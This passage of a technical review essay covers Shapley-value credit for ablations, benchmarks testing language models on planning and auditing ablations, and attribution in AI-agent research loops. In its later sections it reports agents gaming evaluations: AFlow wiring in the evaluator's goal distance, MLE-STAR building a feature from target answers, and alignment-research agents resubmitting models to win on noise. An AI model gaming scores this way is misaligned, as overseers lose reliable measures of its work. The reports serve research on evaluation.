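| Ignore F and use the baseline's score of 60 | 8 | 2 |
| Count it as a crash, with a score of 0 | 38 | −28 |
| Allow only orders in which E comes first | 6 | 4 |

Every row sums to 10, so efficiency doesn't help choose between them. The second treatment is clearly silly, although an automated script could easily apply it. The other two are defensible. Fawcett and Hoos skip forbidden combinations and inactive settings. In a later prototype, they changed linked settings together, which they thought gave a better estimate of the LPG pair's importance.

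A subset can also have more than one score if its parts can run in different orders. *ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the steps that prepare data before training. On one medical dataset, the same three steps led to an accuracy of 0.743 if the pipeline created new features before rescaling the data, and 0.717 if it rescaled first. The ordinary Shapley value averages over the orders in which an analyst could add the parts, but it assumes that every order produces the same finished system. Chang's team therefore defined a new version that gives each step a separate credit for each position in the pipeline.

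### The choice of baseline and of components

Critics of Shapley explanations have focused on the baseline. In 2020, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee showed that the baseline affects methods that credit a model's prediction to its input features. The same year, Sundararajan and Najmi argued that comparing with a single baseline nevertheless has desirable properties. Wever and colleagues cite both papers and accept that the baseline strongly influences the result. They usually choose the default configuration as the baseline, but their method can also average over many baselines. Averaging makes the credits depend less on any one configuration, though someone still has to choose which ones to include.

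In the classifier example, A's credit depends on whether the baseline includes C, the longer training schedule. C adds nothing alone, so the baseline scores 60 either way. If the team regards long training as standard and includes it in the baseline, only A and B share the 10-point gain. A adds 9 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 6, and B's is 4. Two teams with the same final system, baseline score and data could therefore correctly calculate different credits for A: 4.67 if they count C as a change, or 6 if they include it in the baseline.

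Shapley values also depend on how a team divides its work into components. Suppose either of two changes, X and Y, would produce the whole gain of 10 points, so each has a Shapley value of 5. If X consists of two edits that work only together, and the team lists them separately, each edit gets 1.67 and Y gets 6.67. X's share falls from 5 to 3.33 with no change to the code. If either edit is instead enough on its own, the three components get 3.33 each and X's share rises to 6.67. Papers rarely justify how their ablation tables divide a system into rows, but a Shapley calculation needs a reason for the division.

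### Does anyone need the average?

An average over all orders includes many systems that nobody would build. One LPG setting shows how much these systems can affect the average. On another set of planning problems, changing this setting alone raised the mean time from 22 seconds to 372. On the forward path, it was changed eighth and made almost no difference. The tuner had changed 22 settings, so the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/22 to the case where this one comes first. That case alone would add 350/22, or about 16 seconds, of slowdown to the setting's Shapley value, compared with a total gain from tuning of only about 21 seconds. The case is irrelevant to a developer who wants to know whether the tuned planner needs the setting.

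Shapley values are also poor predictions of the effect of removing a component. B's Shapley value is 3.67, but removing B from the full system lowers the score by only one point. The leave-one-out and add-one effects are better guides to removing or adding a single part. Shapley values are suited to dividing a fixed total, such as credit among the teams that contributed the parts.

Publishing the interactions along with the values, as HyperSHAP does, partly answers this objection. Readers who see the interaction of −5 between A and B will know not to drop both. With three components, a team could print all eight scores and let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

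Some evidence also suggests that Shapley values help with practical choices. Wever and colleagues used them to pick the two most important hyperparameters for a task, tuned only those two, and compared the results with those from the picks of an older method based on variance. The Shapley picks generally led to higher accuracy sooner, though not on every dataset. Chang and colleagues used their position-based version to build data pipelines, which reached an average accuracy of 0.847 on 27 datasets, the highest of the practical methods they compared.

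These results support using Shapley values to decide what to try next. They do not test whether the values divide a past gain correctly, because HyperSHAP's picks came from the tunability game and Chang's team measured only the finished pipelines. It is hard to see what experiment could test this, since even in the classifier example, where all eight scores are known exactly, the scores don't determine whether A should get 3, 4.67 or 6 points.

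## Whether language models can plan and check ablations

A rule for dividing credit can help only if someone has run the right ablations, so a research agent that attributes its own improvements has to plan them first. It should also notice when a finished ablation table does not support the paper's claim. Researchers have tested both skills without running experiments, by asking language models which ablations a paper needs or what is wrong with a table.

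### Two planning tasks

Abramovich and Chechik's AblationBench has two tasks. In the author task, a model reads a published paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. The targets are the ablations in the rest of the paper. In the reviewer task, a model reads an entire ICLR submission and proposes up to two missing ablations. The targets are the ablations that the reviewers requested.

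The author task has 83 papers and the reviewer task has 350 submissions. For the author task, annotators recorded only experiments that the papers themselves call ablations. They found 230, of which 41 percent remove a component and 59 percent modify one. (The 230 seem to come from the 62 papers used for testing, which have 3.7 ablations each on average. The other 21 papers served for development.)

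A proposal rarely uses the paper's exact words, so language models also do the matching. Three of them (GPT-5.4, o3-mini and MiniMax M2.5) decide by majority vote whether a proposal changes the same part of the method in a similar way. If a reviewer requested the ablation, the proposal only has to change the same part, unless the review specifies the change. Each judge sees the ablations in a different random order, and in the author task it is not told which list came from the paper.

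Abramovich and Chechik compared the judges' decisions with human ones on 123 plans. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The panel reached 0.66 on authors' ablations and 0.57 on reviewers' requests, levels that Abramovich and Chechik call moderate. This is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but a difference of a point or two between models means little.

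### What the models found

Recall is the share of the target ablations that the model's proposals match, and precision is the share of its proposals that match a target. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a paper on sharpening low-resolution images contains four ablations. Qwen 3.5 proposed five ablations, including all four in the paper, which gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Another paper, on fine-tuning language models, reports only one ablation. A model that proposes that ablation and four others has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

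Abramovich and Chechik gave seven models a single prompt for each paper and averaged the scores over the test papers:

| Model | Author task, recall | Author task, F1 | Reviewer task, recall | Reviewer task, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| o3-mini | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
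| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.4 did best on both tasks, averaging 45 percent recall across them. The scores don't include newer models, which may do better.

Five of the models also worked as agents, with tools for opening files and running commands. This made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and lowered the average F1 of GPT-OSS-120B from 0.31 to 0.17. The tools may have been of little use, since the task consists of reading one document and thinking about it.

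The models were much better at proposing removals than modifications. A removal only requires identifying an important component, but a modification also requires a sensible substitute. When the models did suggest modifications, they tended to vary hyperparameters instead of replacing a central part of the method. GPT-5.4 also did better on computer vision papers (F1 score of 0.45) than on language papers (0.30). Abramovich and Chechik attribute this to vision papers presenting clearly separated components that correspond to the rows of the ablation table.

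They also report that models good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Qwen, for instance, stays close to the text, which helps it recover the authors' ablations but may keep it from proposing missing ones. The table partly supports this, since Llama ranks last on the author task and third on the reviewer task. But GPT-5.4 leads on both, so the trade-off can't be a general rule.

For a human comparison, ten PhD students in machine learning each chose one of 15 papers and planned its ablations from the same shortened text. Their F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 on those papers (another passage gives 0.66 and 0.43). The students were more selective, with 1.82 times the precision, so some of the gap may come from the models proposing a fixed number of ablations however many the paper needs. Ten papers is also a small sample, and the students may have picked papers close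 to their own research. Abramovich and Chechik describe no human test for the reviewer task, so there is no human score to compare with the 45 percent average.

### Good proposals that miss the list

Matching proposed ablations against a fixed list can undercount good ones. Authors have room for only a few ablations, and a model that suggests a different but equally informative experiment gets no credit.

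One submission in the reviewer task made two changes to an attack that detects whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Llama's review noted that the paper never tested either change without the other, and proposed doing so. This is a very basic ablation, but it did not count as a match because no reviewer had asked for it.

To estimate the size of the problem, Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals that GPT-5.4 made for the development papers. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, and another 7 were valuable but did not appear in the paper. Counting those 7 would raise the share of good proposals from 55 to 62 percent, which suggests a modest undercount.

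The check is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-5.4's precision on the test papers was only 0.35. Either the development papers were much easier, or the people who examined them accepted matches that the automatic judges would have rejected. In the second case, the main scores are too low for a reason unrelated to original proposals. Abramovich and Chechik also tested only planning, and an ablation's value remains a matter of opinion until somebody runs it.

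A more basic problem with treating published ablations as the right answers is that the authors chose what to publish. The ablation table for the invented intrusion detector has no row with the GAN removed, so a model would match the published list by proposing to vary the layers but not by proposing to remove the GAN. The author task therefore partly measures how well a model predicts authors' habits, including their cosmetic ablations.

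The reviewer task avoids this problem because its targets are experiments that the authors left out. It also reveals a different error, which is requesting an experiment that the paper already contains. Both Llama and Qwen did this when they requested a test of the cache size for a paper on speeding up language models that look up documents.

### Asking experts to rate the design

Researchers can also ask experts to judge a plan, rather than compare it with a list. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Its task is narrower than those in AblationBench because the model is told which component to test. The model also receives a summary of the paper's background, method and main results, and designs an ablation of that component in up to 300 words.

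Experts rated each design from 1 to 5 on importance (whether the ablation would reveal what the component does), faithfulness (whether the design fits the paper's actual experiments), and soundness (whether another researcher could follow it). They gave their first scores before seeing the original ablation and could adjust them afterwards. This reduces the undercounting problem, because a design can score well without resembling the original.

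The team tested 18 models on 100 examples each. For comparison, two experts wrote designs for 20 examples, and the raters scored these and the original ablations without knowing which was which:

| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| Original papers | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (best model) | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
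| o4-mini | 4.23 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (lowest) | 3.27 | 3.08 | 3.49 | 3.28 |

The two experts, who designed the ablations from scratch, scored as well as the original papers. The best model came closest to the experts on importance, perhaps because the task already named the component, and fell furthest behind on faithfulness. In GPT-4o's low-scoring designs, the team found experiments that contradicted the paper's baseline and others that ablated only part of the component.

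Many of these errors may be easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20 poor designs each from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, had experts write up to 50 words of feedback, and asked the same model to try again. GPT-4o's faithfulness rose from 2.1 to 4.2 and its soundness from 2.0 to 4.6. Part of that rise would probably have happened without the feedback, because the team selected designs with low scores and a model's second attempt tends to be closer to its average. A comparison with second attempts made without feedback would have shown how much the feedback contributed.

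Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so Zhao and colleagues also tried language models as raters. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini, their main automatic judge, showed no gap between people and models. For faithfulness, GPT-4.1-mini gave the human experts 4.84 and DeepSeek-R1 4.85, while the expert raters had given them 4.93 and 4.00.

The team then tested 14 models as judges. For each example, they calculated the correlation between a judge's scores and the experts' scores across the 18 designs, then averaged over the examples. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.31 for overall quality, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in the experts' scores. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.19. The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.78, so disagreement among them explains little of the judges' low correlations.

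The judges in AblationBench seem more reliable, although kappa and correlation are not directly comparable. Their task is also easier, because checking whether two descriptions refer to the same experiment mostly takes careful reading. To assess whether an experiment is faithful to a paper, a judge has to detect the same contradictions that the designer missed.

### Auditing a table with two missing rows

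A model that plans sensible ablations may still accept a misleading table. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Act As a Real Researcher* with 82 handwritten tasks, two of which concern ablations. The tasks were meant to be easy for human researchers and hard for agents.

In the harder one, the agent is a co-author with 18 hours left before a submission deadline. It receives an excerpt from the paper and 150 experiment logs. The excerpt has this table, in which 1 means that a component is on and each score is an average over 25 seeds (the two empty rows are added here):

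| A | B | C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | missing |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | missing |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.780 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.981 |

The draft includes the claims that A is the primary driver of performance and that removing it lowers accuracy across all configurations. The agent has to work out which configurations are missing and whether leaving them out looks like cherry-picking.

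Four pairs of configurations differ only in A, and the table has complete results for two of them. B is off in both, and A adds 0.179 without C and 0.177 with it. The table can't show A's effect when B is on, because it lacks 010 and 011, the only configurations with B on and A off.

Suppose 011 scored 0.98. Removing A from the full system would then lower accuracy from 0.981 to 0.980, a loss of only 0.001. The two cases below use invented values for the missing scores and keep all six published ones:

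| Scores of 010 and 011 | A's leave-one-out effect | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Shapley value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.723 and 0.802 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.123 | 0.078 |
| 0.900 and 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.078 |

In the first case, A and B do not interact, and the draft is right that A matters most. In the second, B can do almost everything A does, and B deserves more than twice as much credit. The published scores fit both cases equally well, so they do not support the draft's claim.

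The gap alone does not prove that anyone hid a bad result. B might depend on A's output, in which case 010 and 011 could not run, or the team might have run out of time. A good auditor would point out that "across all configurations" is false as written and ask why the runs are missing. The auditor could also recommend running 011 before the deadline, because the two cases differ by 0.178 on that configuration and one run would probably distinguish them.

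The logs may not add much, because six configurations with 25 seeds each make exactly 150 runs, so the logs probably cover the same six rows as the table. Wang and colleagues do not print them, so readers can't tell whether they include any sign of a failed run. The task is also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the instructions tell the agent that some of the eight configurations are missing, while a co-author would have to suspect this without being told.

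In the other task, the agent has to write a paragraph about a draft ablation table, given the configuration files and logs. The table is cumulative. The baseline scores 61.2, adding A raises the score to 66.2, then adding B raises it to 67.2 and adding C raises it to 67.7. The intended message, according to a note, is that A provides the largest gain. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent should check the table against what the team ran and correct any discrepancy. Even if every number were right, the message would need a qualification, because A gets 5 of the 6.5 points when it is added first, but the table does not show what B or C would add to the baseline alone.

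### How the agents scored

Wang and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two ablation tasks. Both belong to a category called Context, which tests whether an agent can judge research by the norms of its field. The 16 combinations of model and agent software in the main comparison passed between 44.1 and 64.7 percent of the Context tasks. The best was Claude Opus 4.7 with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands. The percentages imply that the category has about 34 tasks, so the best combination passed about seven more than the worst. Each combination attempted each task once.

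The scores are harder to interpret because the grading relies heavily on searching the agent's answer for expected words. In one task outside this category, a supervisor tells the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 to fit a hypothesis. Kimi K2.6 left the data unchanged and explained that the change would be scientific misconduct, but it failed because its answer contained none of the listed phrases, such as "cannot" or "will not". An agent could likewise find both missing configurations and fail because it did not use the expected words, or pass by using them without understanding why the configurations matter.

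One case study gives more direct evidence about checking tables. Agents reviewed a manuscript with fabricated results, in which every number ended in the same decimal digit. Almost every agent missed this and criticised smaller faults. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed it when running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but missed it in another program, Hermes Agent, where it listed many other objections. Each setup was tried only once, so the difference could come from the software or from chance.

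## Which changes mattered in systems improved by AI agents

Research agents now improve machine learning systems on their own, mostly with a simple loop. The agent edits the code, runs it and checks the score. If the score has risen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it undoes the edit. After a few hundred rounds, the score is usually higher, and the code may contain dozens of changes. The history of kept edits looks like a cumulative ablation table because each edit is listed with its apparent gain, but an edit can be kept even if it had no effect.

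### How a useless edit survives

Suppose an agent tries 700 edits, none of which has any effect, and keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best one recorded so far. The baseline and the 700 edited systems then give 701 random draws from the same distribution. The second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest yet, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of kept edits is

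1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier seed calculation, the best score will on average be about 1.6 points above the true score.

Real improvements let more useless edits through. The score recorded for a much better system is again a single draw, which later attempts can beat by luck. If three large improvements are spread evenly through the 700 attempts, they divide the search into four stretches of about 175 systems. Each stretch lets through 4.7 useless edits on average, so the agent ends up with about 22 kept edits, of which 19 do nothing. (Many real edits do harm, which would lower this number.)

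*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a paper on a self-improving detector of faked medical images, shows how much a score can depend on the random seed. The top-scoring configuration reached 87.0 with one seed but only 76.5 and 74.5 with two others. Its average of 79.3 was no better than a control that did no learning. Another configuration, whose best score was 86.5, averaged 84.0 over two seeds.

Plots of the best score so far can hide the noise in these searches. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes a framework for legal agents, the scores of successive candidates swung by several points, but the best score so far rose steadily from 45.3 to 55.8 percent for one of the two agents tested. A best-so-far curve cannot fall, so noise would have made it rise even if the edits were useless. The framework audits gains before keeping them, which may remove some that were due to chance.

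An edit can also contain several changes, which the loop scores together. If one change adds 2 points and another removes 1, the loop keeps both. Rerunning the edit with new seeds won't reveal the harmful change, because the edit as a whole does add a point, so finding it requires an ablation.

### Adding each surviving edit to the baseline

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, ran such ablations on agents that control robots, mostly in simulation. These agents combine language models with modules for perception, memory and planning. One of them, MapGPT, navigates by following written instructions. Three search procedures (ADAS, AFlow and KDLoop) used a coding agent to edit MapGPT. The team then tested the edited versions on episodes the searches had not used, running each system through them three times.

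All three searches improved MapGPT. For two of them, the team measured the add-one effect of every surviving edit:

| System | Success rate | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.4% | |
| KDLoop: action concept only | 45.1% | +5.7 |
| KDLoop: stop gate only | 39.7% | +0.3 |
| KDLoop: full system | 44.9% | +5.6 |
| AFlow: elevation deadband only | 44.6% | +5.2 |
| AFlow: decision rules only | 39.2% | −0.2 |
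| AFlow: history tags only | 35.8% | −3.6 |
| AFlow: full system | 46.0% | +6.6 |

In KDLoop, the action-concept edit alone gives the whole gain, and the stop gate adds nothing detectable. But that edit combines two changes, making the agent tolerate small errors in elevation and rewriting the descriptions of headings. AFlow's best edit introduces a similar tolerance, and the two searches found it independently, which suggests that the tolerance is the useful part.

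AFlow's result is less clear. The effects of adding each of the three edits alone sum to 1.4 points, but the full system gains 6.6. If the numbers are exact, interaction between the edits adds the other 5.2 points, and the history tags may be useful once the other edits are in place. The spread between passes gives this interaction a standard error of about 2.8, so it could also be noise. Running the full system without the history tags would show whether to delete them, which can't be determined from the 3.6-point loss when they are added alone.

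The team also tested edits to two other systems. In SmartWay, another navigation agent, ADAS had produced a 4-point gain during its search but a 9-point loss on new episodes. One edit, a vote among three samples, lowered the success rate by 7.0 points on its own. In ExploreEQA, which explores a building to answer questions, KDLoop's four edits each changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +2.0 points. Across the three systems, four of the eleven edits tested lowered the success rate when added alone, and only two raised it by more than 2 points.

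Zhou and colleagues report that the optimisers did not distinguish the useful MapGPT edits from the others during the search. The optimisers had detailed logs of every episode but often relied on the overall success rate to choose their next edits. The team does not report a numerical attribution from each optimiser, so nobody can calculate how inaccurately the optimisers assigned credit. The comparison shows that an agent can find an improvement without finding out which of its edits caused it.

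The team removed some log entries in a fourth system to see whether the agents would notice a problem that left the score unchanged. Only KDLoop reported the missing entries, and it did so late. In SmartWay, AFlow obtained its best score by connecting the agent to the evaluator's measurement of the distance to the goal, which a real robot would not have. An ablation would have shown that this edit really did raise the score, so someone also had to read the code to find the problem.

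MapGPT's action-concept edit seemed to help on two real robots, where successes rose from 18 to 24 out of 48. That difference could easily be luck, but it is in the same direction as in the simulations. Two of the ExploreEQA edits brought no improvement on the robots.

### Freezing the best change of each kind

Separating the kinds of change before the search begins makes attribution easier afterwards. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, did this for programs that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. They allowed an agent to edit only one part of the program, or "axis", in each search:

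- Feature: the physical quantities calculated from a material's formula or structure.
- Model: the learning algorithm and its settings.
- Representation: learned numerical codes for the chemical elements.
- Data: extra training examples.

All four searches covered four tasks where the program is given only a material's formula. The first three also covered six tasks where it is given the positions of the atoms as well, which makes seven searches in total. Each made about 100 attempts, and 131 of the 699 attempts that returned a score improved on the version they had started from.

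During a search, the agent saw an average over five splits of the training data. The team then froze the best code from each axis and tested it once on data for materials the agent had never seen. These materials came from the same ten tasks, so the test does not show whether the changes would help with other properties.

For each of the ten tasks, the team picked the frozen change with the best search score. Nine of these picks improved on the baseline in the new data, and the same nine were still the best of the available options. If the search scores had been uninformative, only 2.3 picks would have been expected to remain best. The exception was a task with only 128 test cases, where the chosen change had cut the error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search but raised it from 25.53 to 26.11 on the new data.

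Six of the seven frozen changes still had a positive average gain across tasks on the new data. The seventh, the Representation change for the six structure tasks, had gained 1.4 percent during the search but lost 3.0 percent on the new data. A system that combined the winning changes from every axis would have included it, and the loss could have gone unnoticed if the final score was good.

The team also combined the Feature and Model changes for those six tasks. Feature alone reduced the error by 14.6 percent on average, Model alone by 7.1 percent, and the two together by 26.3 percent, which is 4.6 points more than the sum of the separate reductions. Ning and colleagues chose this pair after seeing the results on the new data, so the combination was tested less strictly than the separate changes.

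This design measures the gain from each axis but not from the individual edits within it. The frozen Feature code for the structure tasks includes bond geometry, strain, oxidation states and other quantities, and the agent's Feature search had recorded 31 improvements. The 14.6 percent gain is the combined effect of all this code. Some of the quantities may contribute nothing, and an ablation within the axis could identify them.

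### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example of the loop provides much less evidence about individual edits. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent edits a language model's training code, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. He applied it to nanochat, his project for training small models.

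Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid) lists several of them. One sharpened the model's attention, which had been spread too thinly over the text. Others added missing regularisation, widened an attention window, and changed the initial weights and optimiser settings.

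Karpathy found the edits in a 12-layer model and then applied all of them to a 24-layer one. Training the larger model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, then took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, a reduction of 11 percent. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of his post, the improvements were additive and carried over to the larger model.

The result at 24 layers is good evidence that the edits were not all luck, because a chance low loss in a small model would not speed up a larger one. It is weaker evidence about each edit, because the 11 percent gain was measured with all 20 applied together and could have come entirely from three of them. Nor does keeping 20 edits show that most of them work, since in the earlier calculation about 22 of 700 attempted edits were kept when only three were useful.

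"Additive" can also mean two things. One is that each edit lowered the loss further when the agent added it to the earlier ones, which the rule for keeping edits guarantees, at least for the recorded scores. The other is that the edits' separate effects sum to the total, which would require testing each edit on its own. The claim that the edits carried over to the larger model is also ambiguous, since some could have stopped helping there while others helped more, as happened with several changes to the Transformer.

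The counts also vary. An earlier report from Garry's List on a larger nanochat run lists 276 experiments and 29 kept edits. If this was the same run, at least nine kept edits were left off the final list. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that a second round cut the training time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. For that round he had told the agent to look at modded-nanogpt, a project where people compete to speed up this kind of training, so some of the credit may belong to its contributors.

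No outside group appears to have retested the edits one by one. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, lists the speed-up among "anecdotes" about their contributions to research, and Schmid warns that the work was not a controlled study. Testing the 20 edits would not be hard. A leave-one-out study of the larger model needs 21 systems, or 63 runs with three seeds each, which would take about 113 hours on the same machine at about 1.8 hours per run.

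### Using ablations to choose the next edit

An agent can also run ablations during the search. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, built an agent for Kaggle competitions, in which entrants write programs to make predictions from a dataset and the best earn medals. The agent starts by searching the web for suitable models and combining them into a working program. It then repeats these steps:

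1. It writes and runs a script that disables or modifies parts of the program, one variation at a time.
2. It summarises the results and picks the block of code whose change affected the score most, giving preference to blocks it has not yet worked on.
3. It tries four ways of rewriting that block and keeps the best one if it improves the score.

The agent goes through this cycle four times. The ablation results only guide the search, and no model receives a training reward for them.

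On 22 competitions with three seeds each, MLE-STAR won a medal in 43.9 percent of runs using the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. AIDE, an earlier agent that revises whole programs, won one in 25.8 percent with the same model. The paper's introduction compares AIDE's 25.8 percent with the 63.6 percent that MLE-STAR achieved using a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that comparison mixes the effects of the agent and the model.

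The 18-point difference reflects more than the ablations, because MLE-STAR also searches the web, combines several finished programs, and checks for unused data and for leaks from the test set. Without the combination step, it won medals in 37.9 percent of runs, a lead of 12 points over AIDE with a standard error of about 8. Any real part of that lead is the combined effect of the ablations, the web search and the checks.

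Nam and colleagues found that the earliest rounds of rewriting brought the largest improvements, and suggested that this was because the ablations direct the agent to the most influential code first. But almost any search finds the easy gains early, so the same pattern could occur without the ablations. The experiments in the main text vary the language model, the way of combining programs and the checks, but not the ablation step. Comparing the system with a version that picks code blocks to rewrite at random, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the ablations help.

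Ablations also may not find the best place to edit. A large effect shows that the program relies on a block, but not that the block can be improved. HyperSHAP's ablation and tunability games differed in the same way. A block that contributes nothing because of a mistake would have a small effect in the ablation, but fixing it might improve the program the most.

The study includes a clear case of a harmful edit that raised the validation score. When the team switched off the check for leaks in one competition, the agent built a feature from the answers it was supposed to predict. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 0.819 to 0.868, while accuracy on the test data fell from 0.803 to 0.734. An ablation on the validation data would have made that feature look very valuable.

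### Training on the final score alone

In all these loops the language model itself stays the same. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, also trained one with an outcome reward. A model called the ideator proposes an idea in words, another language model turns it into code, and a cluster of processors runs it. The reward depends only on the result. There were two research problems:

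| Problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pretrain a small language model within 25 minutes | 1 / validation loss |
| Train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems | Highest validation accuracy during training |

The team first used these scores to guide a search, without training the ideator. In each round, the ideator received earlier ideas with their results and generated both variations on the successful ones and new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8 percent. On the pretraining problem, the search cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution takes 2.1 minutes.

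These gains also haven't been broken down by how much each change contributed. The best mathematics recipe came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that training worked better without the probability ratio ρ and the clipping that PPO introduced. It then tuned the hyperparameters with both removed. The gain of 21.4 points therefore combines the effects of changing the algorithm and tuning its settings, as in the comparison of TRPO with PPO. The best pretraining recipe combined changes to the architecture, new hyperparameters and an average over several versions of the weights.

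Si and colleagues then used the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, training the open model Qwen3-30B to generate ideas. The average reward rose, but the best reward did not. The model's reasoning became shorter, and it converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

The outcome reward probably favoured easy ideas because they are less likely to fail. Suppose an easy idea succeeds 95 percent of the time and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious one succeeds 60 percent of the time and reaches 0.65. If a failed run gets zero reward, the average reward is 0.475 for the easy idea and 0.39 for the ambitious one. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so it favours the easy idea. A search that keeps the best result would favour the ambitious one, which may be why the search found better recipes using the same kind of score.

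If a proposal contains one useful change and two useless ones, training on this reward makes all three more likely. The convergence on simple ideas may have reduced the number of useless additions, but it did so by narrowing the search. The experiment had no group trained with an attribution reward, so it cannot show whether rewarding correct attribution would have kept the proposals more varied.

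### Alignment methods with untested parts

Separating a method's useful parts from its useless ones matters more when the goal is to make a model safer, because developers may want to apply the method to a different and more capable model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

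For all ten behaviours, the top method as a whole beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The size of the gains during the search is less certain because each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which the team acknowledges biases the winning scores upwards. A monitor also found 26 cases where an agent deliberately exploited the noise, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

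Chen and colleagues did try to find out what made the methods effective, but only for sycophancy. They reran the whole search with restrictions on the training objective or the data. The score is the share of the distance from the original model to perfect performance that a method closes, combined over several benchmarks:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
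| Plain fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Plain fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Adding the KL term lets the model also learn from the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and this closed about two thirds of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the unrestricted search. The winner of the unrestricted search also used a copy whose internal activations the agent had shifted away from sycophancy. The team thinks this shift accounts for much of the remaining gap.

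From this, the team concludes that the training objective mattered and the data did not. The comparison cannot test the claim about data, because it varies the data only under plain fine-tuning, where neither kind worked well. If a search free to use any objective but limited to public data had also scored about 6 percent, the data would matter as much as the objective. The team suggests that data generated by the model becomes useful only with an objective that can exploit it, which would be an interaction between the two.

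The team also ran only one search under each restriction. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, it removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as web access or the shared record of results. The best scores after 150 methods ranged from 17.1 to 29.4 percent, and the team reports that scores varied more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions. Variation of that size could explain the gap between 18.7 and 26.4 percent. The jump from 4.5 to 18.7 percent is more convincing but still needs repeating.

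Restricting a search shows how well agents can do without a tool, much as HyperSHAP's tunability game does, but not which parts of the winning method produced its score. Removing parts of the finished method would test that, but Chen's team does not seem to have done so. The winning methods may contain useless parts, because methods became more complex as the searches went on. More complex methods tended to score higher, but the link weakened or reversed when the team compared methods from the same stage of a search.

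The winning method against deception used six families of training examples and closed 82 percent of the distance to perfect performance. Before seeing the result, the agent wrote a description that named one pairing as the central mechanism. In one half of the pair, the model corrects a false statement, and in the other it accepts a true statement in identical wording. The agent could not revise the description afterwards, so it could not invent an explanation to fit the score. But the explanation remains untested, because any of the other families might have produced the good score. Training the full system and six versions that each omit one family, with three seeds each, would take 21 runs of about half an hour on one GPU, far less time than the original search.

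## Rewards that already score a part's contribution

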